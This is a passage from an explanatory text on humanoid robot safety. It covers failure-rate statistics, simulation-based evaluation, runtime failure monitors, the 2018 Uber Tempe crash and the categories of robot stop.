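Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were "falsehoods" it would discredit in court. Gruendel says that the company attributed his dismissal at the time to a change in business direction, and that he had received a raise and a favourable review weeks earlier. If documents confirm this, they will weaken Figure's explanation for the dismissal, but they won't show how hard the robot hits. Figure could point to a June 2025 post in which Gruendel praised its "safety-forward approach", although the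 post was about the robot's battery.

The complaint contains allegations, not court findings. Kalil reported soon after the filing that Figure had not yet submitted its response. Repeating the impact test on the same model may now be hard, because Figure has moved to a newer humanoid and had most of its Figure 02 robots melted down in September 2026 to protect details of their design.

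## Estimating how often a learned robot will fail

Limits on speed and force make a mistake less harmful, but they don't show how often the learned policy will make one. The warehouse example has so far used a made-up rate of one fall per 1,000 hours. Measuring the actual rate takes far more testing than showing that the robot can do the job. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) makes this distinction between capability and reliability because robots at work meet conditions that differ from their training, and errors compound.

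### The rule of three

Suppose a robot carries a box 300 times without dropping it. Its failure rate could still be well above zero. If p is the probability of failure in one trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p would make a perfect run unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect run has only a 5% chance of happening:

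(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a robot completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%. In a fleet of warehouse robots that carries 32,000 boxes a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 320 dropped boxes a day. A single failure in the trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

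*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) notes that tests of robots handling objects often stop at 10 to 60 trials. Even 60 trials without a failure leave an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate. When a robot succeeds only some of the time, about 100 real runs are enough to measure its success rate to within ten percentage points, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026).

Larger tests soon take a lot of labor. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) cites an evaluation in which 2,500 runs took 100 hours of human work, or 2.4 minutes each. Showing that a robot fails less than once in 100,000 runs would require 300,000 runs without a failure. At that pace, those runs would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of work for one person.

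The trials also have to be independent and representative of the conditions the robot will work in. Three hundred runs with the same box on the same dry floor provide much less information than 300 independent trials, and almost none about how often the robot will fail on wet floors.

### One injury per million hours

The same reasoning works for hours instead of trials. If injuries happen at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when λ is about 3/T.

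A draft safety standard for humanoids reportedly limits serious tipping injuries to one per million operating hours, though the drafters can still change the number. The figure appears to come from The Information, whose *Robot Makers Wrestle With How to Safely Pull the Plug on Humanoids* describes a rift among roboticists over how strict the standards should be.

Showing with 95% confidence that a robot meets this limit would take about 3 million hours without such an injury. The example fleet works 584,000 hours a year, so it would need just over five years. If one injury happened, it would take about 4.7 million hours, or eight years.

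A fleet that only just meets the limit would almost certainly fail this test, since it has a 5% chance of going 3 million hours without an injury. The example warehouse only just meets the limit after its managers reroute the robots, with one broken bone every twenty months, or almost exactly one per million hours. A fleet would need an injury rate below a quarter of the limit to have an even chance of passing.

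A manufacturer with 1,000 similar robots in similar warehouses could collect the hours in about six months. Another shortcut is to estimate the injury rate from the number of falls, about 11 in the example fleet's first week. That estimate is only as accurate as the figures for how often workers are within reach of a falling robot and how often a robot falling on a worker causes serious injury.

### Correcting a simulation with real runs

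Simulated runs are cheap and can't hurt anyone, but a simulator may get friction, lighting or contact wrong. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for this by repeating some of the simulated trials on a real robot. In simplified form, their estimate is

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score)

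The second average comes only from the paired trials. If the simulator gives an average score of 0.70 and the real robot scores 0.08 lower on average in the paired trials, the estimate is 0.62.

Researchers tested a robot arm that had learned to put a tomato on a plate, using about 120 other objects in its place, most of them toy kitchen items. Each object received a score from 0 to 1, averaged over five starting positions. With 60 objects tested both on the real robot and in simulation, plus 700 tested only in simulation, the 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. By the researchers' measure of savings, reaching the same precision without simulation would have taken over 25% more real trials.

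The benefit depends on how well simulated results predict real ones. The correlation between them was 0.72 in the tomato experiment. In another experiment, with a larger policy, it was about −0.05, and simulation did not help.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) describes a method that does not need paired trials. Before each real trial, the method places imaginary bets against every possible failure rate. It rules out a rate once the bets against it have multiplied the starting stake by 20, and the remaining rates form the interval. A collection of simulators guides the bets, but only real results determine whether they win, so bad simulators make the interval wider without making it invalid. In tests that included a humanoid following joystick commands and a four-legged robot hit by a pendulum, the intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those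 from comparable methods.

Neither method helps much with very rare failures. If the real robot fails once in 100 runs in a way the simulator never reproduces, 60 paired trials have a 55% chance of missing it. In Chen and Weng's method, the largest permitted bet multiplies the stake by 1/(1 − p) after each trial without a failure. After n such trials, that bet rules out a failure rate of p only if (1 − p)ⁿ has fallen to 0.05, which is the same condition as the rule of three. The simulators can make estimates of average performance more precise, but they can't reduce the 3 million hours needed.

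### Video models that predict outcomes

Building an accurate simulation of a warehouse can take months. A learned video model needs only a starting picture and the robot's commands to generate a video of what would happen next. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) let a policy act inside such videos for eight seconds at a time, while people judged whether it completed the task.

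The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policy versions on a two-armed tabletop robot. The video model ranked the policies well but predicted success rates that were too low. It also correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce one policy's success more than a new background would, and that extra objects on the table would matter least.

A good ranking is useful to a developer choosing between two policies, but a safety assessment needs the actual failure rate. Predicted success rates can correlate well with real ones and still be far off. *SimFoundry* (2026) includes a dish-stacking task on which one policy succeeded in every real trial but only 34% of simulated ones, even though simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.883 across three policies.

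*Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) compared a video model's predictions with 105 real runs across seven policies. The model received the recorded commands from each run. Its predicted success rates differed from the real ones by 4.76 percentage points on average, but it predicted success in only a third of the runs that succeeded. The published percentages imply that 9 of the 105 real runs succeeded and that the model predicted 10 successes, of which only 3 were correct. The average difference was small because most of the missed successes were offset by false ones.

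A video model's most dangerous mistake is to predict success when the robot would fail. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* that robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, which makes failures harder for video models to predict. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that an existing model generated video of completed tasks after failed grasps. Additional training on altered actions cut the average error from 12.92 to 7.08 points, measured against a physics simulation rather than real robots. Video models also tend to drift over time. Ma and colleagues analysed 324,000 generated video segments and found that following the robot's commands faithfully over a long run mattered more than producing realistic pictures.

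An estimate that is off by five or seven percentage points is tolerable when a policy drops a third of its boxes, but it can't be used to check a failure rate of one in a million. Eight seconds of tabletop video is also little help in predicting whether a humanoid will fall after six hours of walking.

### Searching for conditions that break the policy

Most random trials test easy cases. A tester can instead look for the lighting, objects or instructions that make a policy fail. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) describes a way to do this without running the robot in each new condition. Software edits pictures from normal runs, for example to change the lighting, and an anomaly detector measures how unfamiliar the edited pictures are to the policy. The more unfamiliar they are, the lower the predicted success rate.

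In more than 500 real trials under twelve altered conditions, the predicted and real success rates differed by just under 19 percentage points on average. Such predictions are too inaccurate for a safety case, but good enough for deciding which conditions to test first. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) addresses how to choose which camera positions, table heights and object positions to test when only 100 real trials are possible.

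The Gemini Robotics Team used its video model to search for unsafe behaviour. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot reached for the block and touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid with scissors still inside. The team recreated both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. A force limit might have protected the hand, but ordinary safety controllers don't check for objects left inside a laptop.

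A search for failures in humanoids could concentrate on balance. *Knowing Their Limits* (Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, 2026) describes a project with Siemens that used simulation to find rare states in which a humanoid can't stop safely, including some that would be dangerous to create with a real robot.

A search finds weaknesses but does not show how often they will cause failures. If a robot falls on ten of the 50 strange floors a tester tries, its fall rate in the warehouse is not 20%, because that rate also depends on how often each condition occurs there. Suppose the robot falls 5% of the times it steps on loose packing film, and it steps on film once in 2,000 hours. Film then causes one fall per 40,000 hours for each robot, or about 15 falls a year across the fleet. The 5% can be measured in a laboratory, but the 2,000 hours can only be estimated from data collected in the warehouse.

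### When the estimate stops applying

A failure rate applies only to a particular policy in particular conditions. In an extreme example from *ROBOGATE* (2026), the same version of a policy was nearly perfect in one simulator and failed completely in another, which had different physics and camera images.

Moving the example robots to a second warehouse might expose them to a shinier floor or narrower aisles. New users, such as temporary workers, may give different instructions or walk closer to the robots than trained staff do. The light from a loading door can also change with the season.

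Software updates make failure rates harder to estimate. If the manufacturer replaces the policy every month, each version collects only about 49,000 hours in the example fleet. With no injuries, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 62 injuries per million hours. Even five years without an injury would not directly demonstrate a rate of one per million hours for any single version.

After a minor update, discarding all the old evidence would be excessive. The manufacturer can rerun the conditions in which earlier versions fell and compare the new fall rate with the old one. If the rates are similar, the manufacturer can reasonably give the older hours some weight, but calculating how much requires assumptions about how similar the two policies are. If the policy has been wholly retrained, the older hours should initially count for very little.

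### Releasing the robots in stages

Since testing can't settle the matter in advance, early operation has to supply some of the evidence. In a staged release, the operator starts with a few robots in easier conditions and adds more only if the results stay within limits chosen beforehand. The example warehouse might use these stages, with invented numbers:

| Stage | Robots | Conditions | Time to reach 10,000 hours |
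|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Aisles closed to workers | 9 weeks |
| 2 | 10 | Shared aisles, reduced speed | 9 weeks |
| 3 | 30 | Shared aisles, full speed | 3 weeks |

The managers allow no more than 12 falls in each stage. If the true rate were one fall per 500 hours, they would expect 20 falls in 10,000 hours, and the chance of seeing 12 or fewer would be below 5%. A fleet that averages one fall per 1,000 hours, the rate the managers assumed, would pass a stage about 80% of the time. Any fall within reach of a worker pauses the release, whatever the total, while someone finds out why it happened.

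Setting the limits beforehand matters because managers who have paid for 100 robots will be tempted to explain away the thirteenth fall. They also shouldn't check the figures every day and move on as soon as the results look good, because an ordinary 95% bound assumes a test length fixed in advance. Chen and Weng's intervals remain valid however often managers check the results, so they suit a gradual release better.

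Good results in one stage may not carry over to the next. Robots in empty aisles never have to swerve around anyone, so managers can't learn from the first stage whether swerving makes them fall. The three stages together provide only 30,000 hours, so even if no one is injured, the upper bound calculated directly from those hours would be 100 injuries per million hours. A staged release mainly limits how many people are exposed while the managers learn how the robots behave. An alarm that predicts failures could reduce that exposure further, but the managers would need to estimate its error rate too.

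### What 270 million miles can show

Driverless cars have far more operating data than humanoids. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, Fortune, 2026).

Waymo's researchers build the human baseline from police crash reports and estimates of the miles people drive in the same areas. They adjust it to reflect the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. They also raise the human figure using a federal estimate that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo, by contrast, has to report its own crashes, including many minor ones, to federal regulators.

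Critics dispute whether these adjustments make the two sets of crashes comparable. The correction for unreported crashes multiplies the human rate by 1/0.68, or about 1.5. If the latest analysis applied it in full, removing it would reduce the 82% to about 74%, and Waymo's cars would still have a much lower crash rate than human drivers.

Another objection is that the average for human drivers includes people who are drunk or exhausted and people in old cars without automatic braking. A sober driver in a new car would be a tougher comparison. The average is a fair benchmark for whether replacing today's traffic with Waymo's cars would reduce injuries, but a less fair one for whether the cars drive as well as a careful person. Waymo also stands to gain from a favourable result, although it publishes crash data that outsiders can analyse.

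The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Crashes in the United States kill roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven, so we would expect only about three deaths in 270 million miles of average human driving. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.1 per 100 million miles, barely below the human average. Waymo's cars have been in some fatal crashes, including one in which a speeding car hit a stationary Waymo.

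A good average can also hide a rare fault that every car shares. Suppose Waymo's cars had 180 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 1,000. If one software fault caused ten more, the reduction would fall from 82% to 81%, which would be easy to miss. But all ten crashes might happen in the same situation, such as at a lane closed for construction, which Waymo's cars have sometimes entered. Cars with the same software are likely to repeat the same mistake until engineers correct it, whereas human drivers make different mistakes from one another.

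The example warehouse could make the same error by reporting only falls per 1,000 hours. If its robots fall half as often as expected, but nearly every fall happens when someone calls to them from behind, the average will look excellent. Recording what the robot was doing and who was nearby before each fall would reveal the pattern after a handful of cases.

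## Predicting failures while the robot is working

A robot that has passed every stage of a careful release will still sometimes fail, and a few seconds' warning may be enough to slow it down or call for help. Runtime monitors are designed to give this warning. At each step, the monitor calculates a score from the camera images, the learned policy's next movements, or both, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Researchers have mostly tested monitors on robot arms doing tasks such as stacking plates, so the results are only a rough guide to how well a monitor would work on a two-legged robot carrying boxes.

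### What a monitor can watch

An unfamiliar observation can be a sign that a robot is about to fail. To detect one, engineers first record data from successful runs, either camera images or the policy's internal features, which are the intermediate numbers its network computes. A monitor then compares the current images or features with the recorded ones, and its score rises when they differ. This method needs no examples of failure, but it can raise false alarms because a robot can succeed in unfamiliar conditions. Agia tested three versions on a simulated task in which two robots close a box. When the box had unusual dimensions, the policy succeeded 41% of the time, but all three versions raised a false alarm in every successful run. In a warehouse, a similar monitor might raise an alarm whenever a supplier changes the logo on its boxes.

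Another sign is disagreement among the policy's possible actions. Many policies generate each chunk of actions partly at random, so running the policy several times on the same picture produces several plans. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the robot may hesitate and hit it. Sentinel, which Agia and colleagues published in 2024, detects plans that keep changing. The policy makes a new plan before the robot has finished the old one, so the two overlap. Sentinel samples many versions of each, measures how much the old and new plans differ over the steps they share, and adds up the differences as the run continues.

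A policy can also be consistently wrong, for example by smoothly putting a box on the wrong shelf. To catch such failures, Sentinel sends video of the run, a description of the task and the time limit to a vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text. The model assesses whether the robot is making progress. It took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is too slow to prevent a collision but may be fast enough for a robot that is stuck. In 20 real runs of a robot tucking in a chair, the check for changing plans caught eight of the ten failures and the vision-language model caught nine. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm in the ten successful runs.

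*SAFE* (2025) describes a classifier that learns from failed runs as well as successful ones. A small network reads the policy's internal features and estimates how likely the task is to fail. *SAFE* found that these features contain similar information about success and failure across tasks, so it tested the classifier on tasks outside its training data. The classifier adds almost no computing time because the policy already calculates the features. However, a warehouse can use it only if the manufacturer gives access to the policy's internals.

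FIPER, another monitor from 2025, by Römer and colleagues, combines two signs of possible failure: unfamiliar observations and disagreement among the robot's sampled actions. Sampling many plans takes time. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) measured about 225 milliseconds for each FIPER check, compared with 67 milliseconds for running the policy once.

All these monitors rely on what has happened so far or how certain the policy seems. But a robot about to tip over a mug can look just like one about to set it down properly. Some newer monitors predict the outcome of a proposed action. ContactGuard predicts the situation after a gripper touches an object and raises an alarm before contact if the grasp is likely to fail. ReAP makes similar predictions throughout a task.

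### Setting the alarm threshold

If the threshold is too low, the monitor will constantly interrupt robots that are working properly. Engineers can use conformal prediction to choose the threshold from successful runs. Suppose the example warehouse records 99 successful deliveries and notes the highest score in each. Engineers sort these scores from lowest to highest and use the 95th as the threshold.

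If the next successful delivery is similar to the earlier ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It crosses the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%. More generally, with n successful runs and a threshold at the kth lowest score,

P(false alarm in a successful run) ≤ (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1)

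This guarantee holds for any distribution of scores, but a stricter limit on false alarms requires more successful runs. Agia used only ten to set the threshold for the chair task. With ten runs, even a threshold at the highest score guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 1/11, or about 9%.

A single threshold may not suit a whole task, since lifting a box might normally produce higher scores than walking with it. Many monitors therefore use a threshold that changes over time:

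ζ_t = μ_t + hσ_t

Here μ_t is the average score of successful runs at time t, σ_t measures how widely those scores vary, and h sets the size of the margin. Engineers calculate μ_t and σ_t from some of the successful runs, then use the rest to choose h so that only a small share of successful runs, α, would cross the threshold at any point. α applies to whole runs because a 5% chance of a false alarm at each moment could produce at least one false alarm in far more than 5% of successful runs.

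The guarantee requires old and new successful runs to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. If the warehouse sets its threshold in summer and darker winter pictures raise all the scores, the false-alarm rate may rise well above 5%. A policy update can also raise the rate by changing the internal features, so engineers should set the threshold again after each update.

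Even when the guarantee holds, it does not limit how many failures the monitor misses. If a monitor gave each run a random score, conformal prediction would still limit its false alarms to 5%, but the monitor would miss about 95% of failures. Engineers would need a representative set of failed runs to estimate the share of failures a monitor misses, and the robot might later fail in a way that none of those runs includes.

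### Learning where a run went wrong

Failed runs are useful for training, but people usually record only that a run failed, not when it went wrong. A robot told to put a carrot in a bowl may grasp the carrot correctly and then drop it beside the bowl. One version of SAFE labels every step of that run as a failure, including the good grasp. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li et al., 2026) introduces a way to find the steps where a run goes wrong without anyone marking them.

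Their monitor, Hide-and-Seek, is a small network with a memory of earlier steps. It reads the policy's internal features and outputs a score, s, between 0 and 1. Training compares failed runs with successful ones, using this penalty for each pair:

L = max(0, m − max s_failed + max s_successful)

The penalty is zero only if the failed run's highest score exceeds the successful run's by at least the margin m. The highest score in a successful run may come from an awkward moment that the robot recovered from, so the network has to learn to tell such moments from real failures.

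A second penalty concerns timing. The training software finds the point in each failed run where the score rises most sharply and treats it as the start of the failure. It penalises the network unless the average score after that point exceeds the average before it by a set margin. In tests with OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, the estimated start of the failure was on average 41.7% of the way through the run. The average estimate from a large AI model given the full videos was 40.1%. This agreement is encouraging, but the averages could match even if the estimates for individual runs differ.

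Park and colleagues trained the monitor on 210 runs of seven simulated tasks, set its threshold by conformal prediction, and tested the monitor on those seven tasks and three unfamiliar ones. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures that the monitor catches and the share of successful runs in which it raises no alarm. A monitor that raised alarms at random would score about 0.5.

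On the unfamiliar tasks, Hide-and-Seek scored 0.83 with OpenVLA, compared with 0.78 for the best version of SAFE. On a real robot arm, it scored 0.91 on an unfamiliar task with cubes, compared with 0.80 for SAFE, and 0.97 on an unfamiliar kitchen task, compared with 0.88. Each of those robot-arm tests had only 40 runs of one task, and SAFE did slightly better on the cube tasks that were in the training data. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that the false-alarm guarantee holds only approximately on unfamiliar tasks, because the successful runs used to set the threshold come from familiar ones.

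Hide-and-Seek takes about a millisecond per step. In the same simulated tasks, a vision-language model took 2.3 seconds and had a balanced accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.84 for Hide-and-Seek. The speed difference probably holds more generally than the accuracy difference, because this vision-language model was fairly small and Sentinel's larger one did well on the chair task.

The scores can also help a robot avoid failures. When the researchers sampled several possible chunks at each step and had the robot carry out the one with the lowest failure score, another policy's success rate rose from 83.4% to 87.4%.

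### Judging a movement before the robot makes it

ReAP, which Liu and colleagues published in October 2026, does not need the policy's internal features. It uses camera images and the actions that the policy proposes. The researchers trained it on successful and failed runs, 300 of them for each policy in one set of simulated tasks. Every step of a successful run has a risk label of 0. In a failed run of T steps, the label rises steadily from 0 to 1:

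y_t = t/(T − 1)

The label is therefore 0.5 halfway through a failed run, whether the robot dropped the object early or late. This is crude, but it avoids treating the first few steps, which usually look normal, as failures.

ReAP has two parts, a detector and a predictor. The detector estimates the current risk. It uses an existing image model to extract features from the camera pictures, compresses them into a list of 256 numbers and converts the list into a risk between 0 and 1. The predictor uses the same list and the proposed actions to estimate what the list will be after the robot has carried out those actions. ReAP then converts the predicted list into a risk in the same way.

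The predictor adds only about 14 milliseconds to the policy's computing time because it doesn't generate a picture of the future. ReAP raises an alarm if either risk crosses its own threshold, which is set from successful runs.

To check whether the predictor uses the proposed actions, the researchers replaced them with actions from another run of the same task. The predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67, so it does use the proposed actions.

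Liu and colleagues compared ReAP with other monitors on 150 simulated OpenVLA runs, half of which failed. The table shows averages over five threshold settings. The RND monitor checks for unfamiliar observations. The false-alarm column is calculated from the published accuracy and the number of failures caught. The last column gives the average time of the first alarm in failed runs, as a fraction of the run's length, with missed failures counted as 1.

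| Monitor | Balanced accuracy | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 0.72 | 67% | 24% | 0.60 |
| SAFE, best version | 0.69 | 49% | 11% | 0.64 |
| FIPER | 0.81 | 68% | 7% | 0.81 |
| ReAP | 0.77 | 81% | 27% | 0.33 |

FIPER had the highest balanced accuracy because it raised few false alarms, but many of its warnings came too late to be useful. Among the failures it caught, the average alarm came about 73% of the way through the run, compared with 17% for ReAP. Liu and colleagues used a vision-language model to estimate when each failure began. On average, FIPER's alarms came almost half a run after that point, while ReAP's came slightly before it. In a one-minute box delivery, FIPER's warning would come 29 seconds after the failure began, and ReAP's five seconds before. FIPER would be better for counting failures at the end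 of a shift, and ReAP would be better for preventing them if the warehouse could tolerate interruptions to a quarter of its successful deliveries.

Training labels also affect this trade-off. Liu and colleagues retrained SAFE with the same rising labels as ReAP, which made it warn earlier. With labels that marked every step of a failed run as a failure, SAFE's balanced accuracy was 0.80 instead of 0.69, but its average alarm time was 0.93. They did not test Hide-and-Seek, so we can't tell from these results whether it is better than ReAP.

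A monitor may raise an early alarm because it has learned which tasks the policy usually fails and has identified one of them, rather than because it has predicted a particular mistake. That might partly explain why ReAP's balanced accuracy fell to 0.68 on three tasks missing from its training data. None of the other monitors in that test did better.

Combining alarms involves a similar compromise. ReAP raises an alarm when either its detector or its predictor does. At one threshold setting, it caught 62 of the 75 failures and raised false alarms in 21 of the 75 successful runs (28%). Requiring both parts to raise an alarm would have cut the false alarms to six, but it would have caught only 41 failures. If each part has a false-alarm rate of at most α, the rate for an alarm from either part can be as high as 2α. This test set α to 15%, but the researchers' way of calculating thresholds does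 not strictly guarantee that each part stays within that limit, so they measured the false alarms directly.

On a real two-armed robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.80 for picking up cubes and 0.90 for stacking plates, with 40 runs per task. The system recorded the alarms but did not change what the robot did, so monitors could be compared fairly on identical runs. However, these tests can't show how many failures an alarm would have prevented.

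### Why most alarms can be false

Half of the OpenVLA test runs failed, but a robot in commercial use should fail much less often. Suppose a group of robots does 1,000 tasks a day and fails 2% of them (these numbers are invented), and a monitor catches 80% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of the successful tasks.

| | Tasks | Alarms | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 20 | 16 | 4 |
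| Successful | 980 | 49 | 931 |
| Total | 1,000 | 65 | 935 |

Only 16 of the 65 alarms are real, or about 25%. The same answer comes from Bayes' rule:

P(failure | alarm) = (0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.25

The monitor is working properly, but successful tasks outnumber failed ones 49 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct ones.

As the robot improves, a larger share of the alarms are false. If the failure rate falls to 0.2%, there are fewer than two real alarms a day and still about 50 false ones, so only 3% of alarms are real. Staff who find nothing wrong 30 times in a row may stop checking. At a 2% failure rate, the error rates from the ReAP test at α = 15% would produce about 17 real alarms and 274 false ones a day.

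At the rates in the table, the example warehouse would get 2,080 alarms a day from its 32,000 boxes, or 130 an hour. That rate would largely determine how many people the warehouse needs to answer alarms. Its managers can measure the real rates during the staged release.

Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more failures. Waiting to see whether the score stays high would also help, but it uses up some of the warning time. It may be better to start with a mild response. If an alarm only slows the robot for ten seconds, 49 false alarms a day would add up to about eight minutes of slow walking. The monitor could require a higher score before it stops the robot or calls a person.

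### The one-second delay in Tempe

False alarms also concerned Uber, whose test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The pedestrian, a 49-year-old woman, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crossing. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 70 km/h with an employee in the driver's seat.

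| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object, then to bicycle |
| 1.5 | The software classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The software recognises that a collision is imminent, and the one-second delay begins |
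| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the car starts a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The employee takes the steering wheel |

The sensors had detected the woman in plenty of time, but the software could not predict her path. It discarded an object's movement history whenever it reclassified the object, so it repeatedly treated her as stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to consider people crossing outside a crosswalk.

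When avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software was designed to wait for one second, or until the employee took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. That worry was reasonable. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, although the report does not attribute those crashes to needless braking.

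The software did not alert the employee when the delay began. She was looking down for most of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision completely. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the car began to slow gently and hit the woman at 63 km/h.

The car was about 22 m from the woman when its software detected the emergency. By a rough calculation, if it had immediately begun braking at 7 m/s², the most the software allowed, instead of delaying, it would have hit her at about 30 km/h. The impact speed would have been somewhat higher than this, because the calculation ignores the time brakes take to reach full force, but she would have had a better chance of surviving.

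Volvo's emergency braking might have prevented the collision. Uber had switched it off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so these results are a best case.

The NTSB named the employee's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. It also found that the limits on emergency braking had increased the risk. Uber later let the car brake as hard as the software permitted, even when braking could only make a crash less severe, and turned Volvo's system back on.

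Instead of waiting a full second to respond, Uber's software could have alerted the employee and begun moderate braking while it checked the hazard. A false alarm would then have caused only a brief slowdown.

### Failed tasks and danger to people

The main objection to using these monitors for safety is that they predict failed tasks rather than danger to people. A gripper that closes on empty air has failed, but it probably hasn't hurt anyone. Most of these monitors also learn from labels that count a run as a success if the robot knocks into a worker and then delivers its box. If engineers include that run when they set the threshold, they will treat the collision as part of normal work.

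The tests measured whether robots closed boxes, stacked plates or put carrots in bowls, not whether anyone nearby was at risk. They did not include a two-legged robot that could fall.

Some failed tasks are dangerous, though, such as a dropped box or a fall in a shared aisle, and a monitor that helps prevent them will reduce the risk. The warehouse could also train a monitor specifically on falls. At the made-up rate of 1.6 falls a day, it would have 150 examples in about three months, roughly as many failures as ReAP had in its OpenVLA training. Injuries should be far too rare to train a monitor this way. Even when a monitor correctly predicts trouble, the warehouse needs a separate prediction of whether the robot can still stop without falling.

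A monitor also makes far too many errors to replace a certified safeguard. A protective stop at performance level d should fail dangerously less than once per million hours, whereas the monitor in the earlier example misses four failures a day. Park and colleagues recommend using Hide-and-Seek alongside other safeguards, such as hardware limits, and do not claim that it guarantees reliable behaviour.

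A monitor can still add protection if it is only allowed to make the robot more cautious. It may slow the robot or request help, but it should not be able to cancel a protective stop or let the robot move faster near people. The managers should keep the same separation distances and force limits they would use without a monitor. In Tempe, Uber relied on complex software and a distracted employee after switching off a simpler braking system that might have saved the woman's life.

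## Stopping a robot without causing new harm

Braking sooner in Tempe would almost certainly have helped, because a car stays upright when it brakes hard. A two-legged robot that stops badly, however, can fall on the person it was stopping to protect. Its designers therefore have to decide what the motors should do during a stop and what posture the robot should end in, as well as what triggers the stop.

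### Protective stops and emergency stops

Protective stops, which are automatic, and emergency stops, which a person triggers, also differ in what they halt. According to IBF Solutions, ISO 10218-2 requires an emergency stop to end every hazardous function of the machine, but a protective stop has to end only those that the protective device covers. In a robot cell with a conveyor, an emergency stop would normally halt both the arm and the conveyor, while a protective stop triggered by a scanner might halt only the arm.

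The standard's lower default reliability for emergency stops makes sense because an emergency stop is a backup. It works only if someone notices the danger, has a button within reach and presses it in time. *Robot stopping functions*, part of a manual for ABB's industrial robots, describes the emergency stop as a complementary measure that must not replace safeguards.

### The three stop categories

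An electrical standard for machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop, which differ in whether and when the motors lose power. Category 0 cuts the power at once. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that each joint then brakes as fast as it can, so an arm may leave its programmed path. In category 1, the robot brakes under power and loses power once it is still. In category 2, it brakes and keeps its power, while the safety controller checks that it stays where it stopped.

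According to Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ*, the company's arms use a category 0 stop for faults and exceeded safety limits, category 1 for the emergency stop, and category 2 for a protective stop triggered by a scanner or light curtain. These are the company's own choices, and other robots need different ones.

| | Category 0: cut power | Category 1: brake, then cut power | Category 2: brake, keep power |
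|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm | After a fault that could make powered braking unreliable | Emergency stop | Brief stop while someone is close |
| Wheeled robot | After a similar fault, if its brakes close without power | Emergency stop, with brakes that hold on a slope | Brief stop for someone crossing its path |
| Robot holding a load | Only if its joints and gripper hold without power | Same condition once it is still | Often best until someone can take the load |
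| Robot holding a person | Could drop them | Only once something else supports them | Keeps supporting them, but may keep squeezing them |
| Two-legged robot | Likely to fall | Only if it ends in a posture that needs no power | Can stand, as long as its balance control works |

Category 0 has drawbacks even for a fixed arm. Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category*, a guide to the Korean company's arms, advises users to avoid it where possible because it wears out the brakes.

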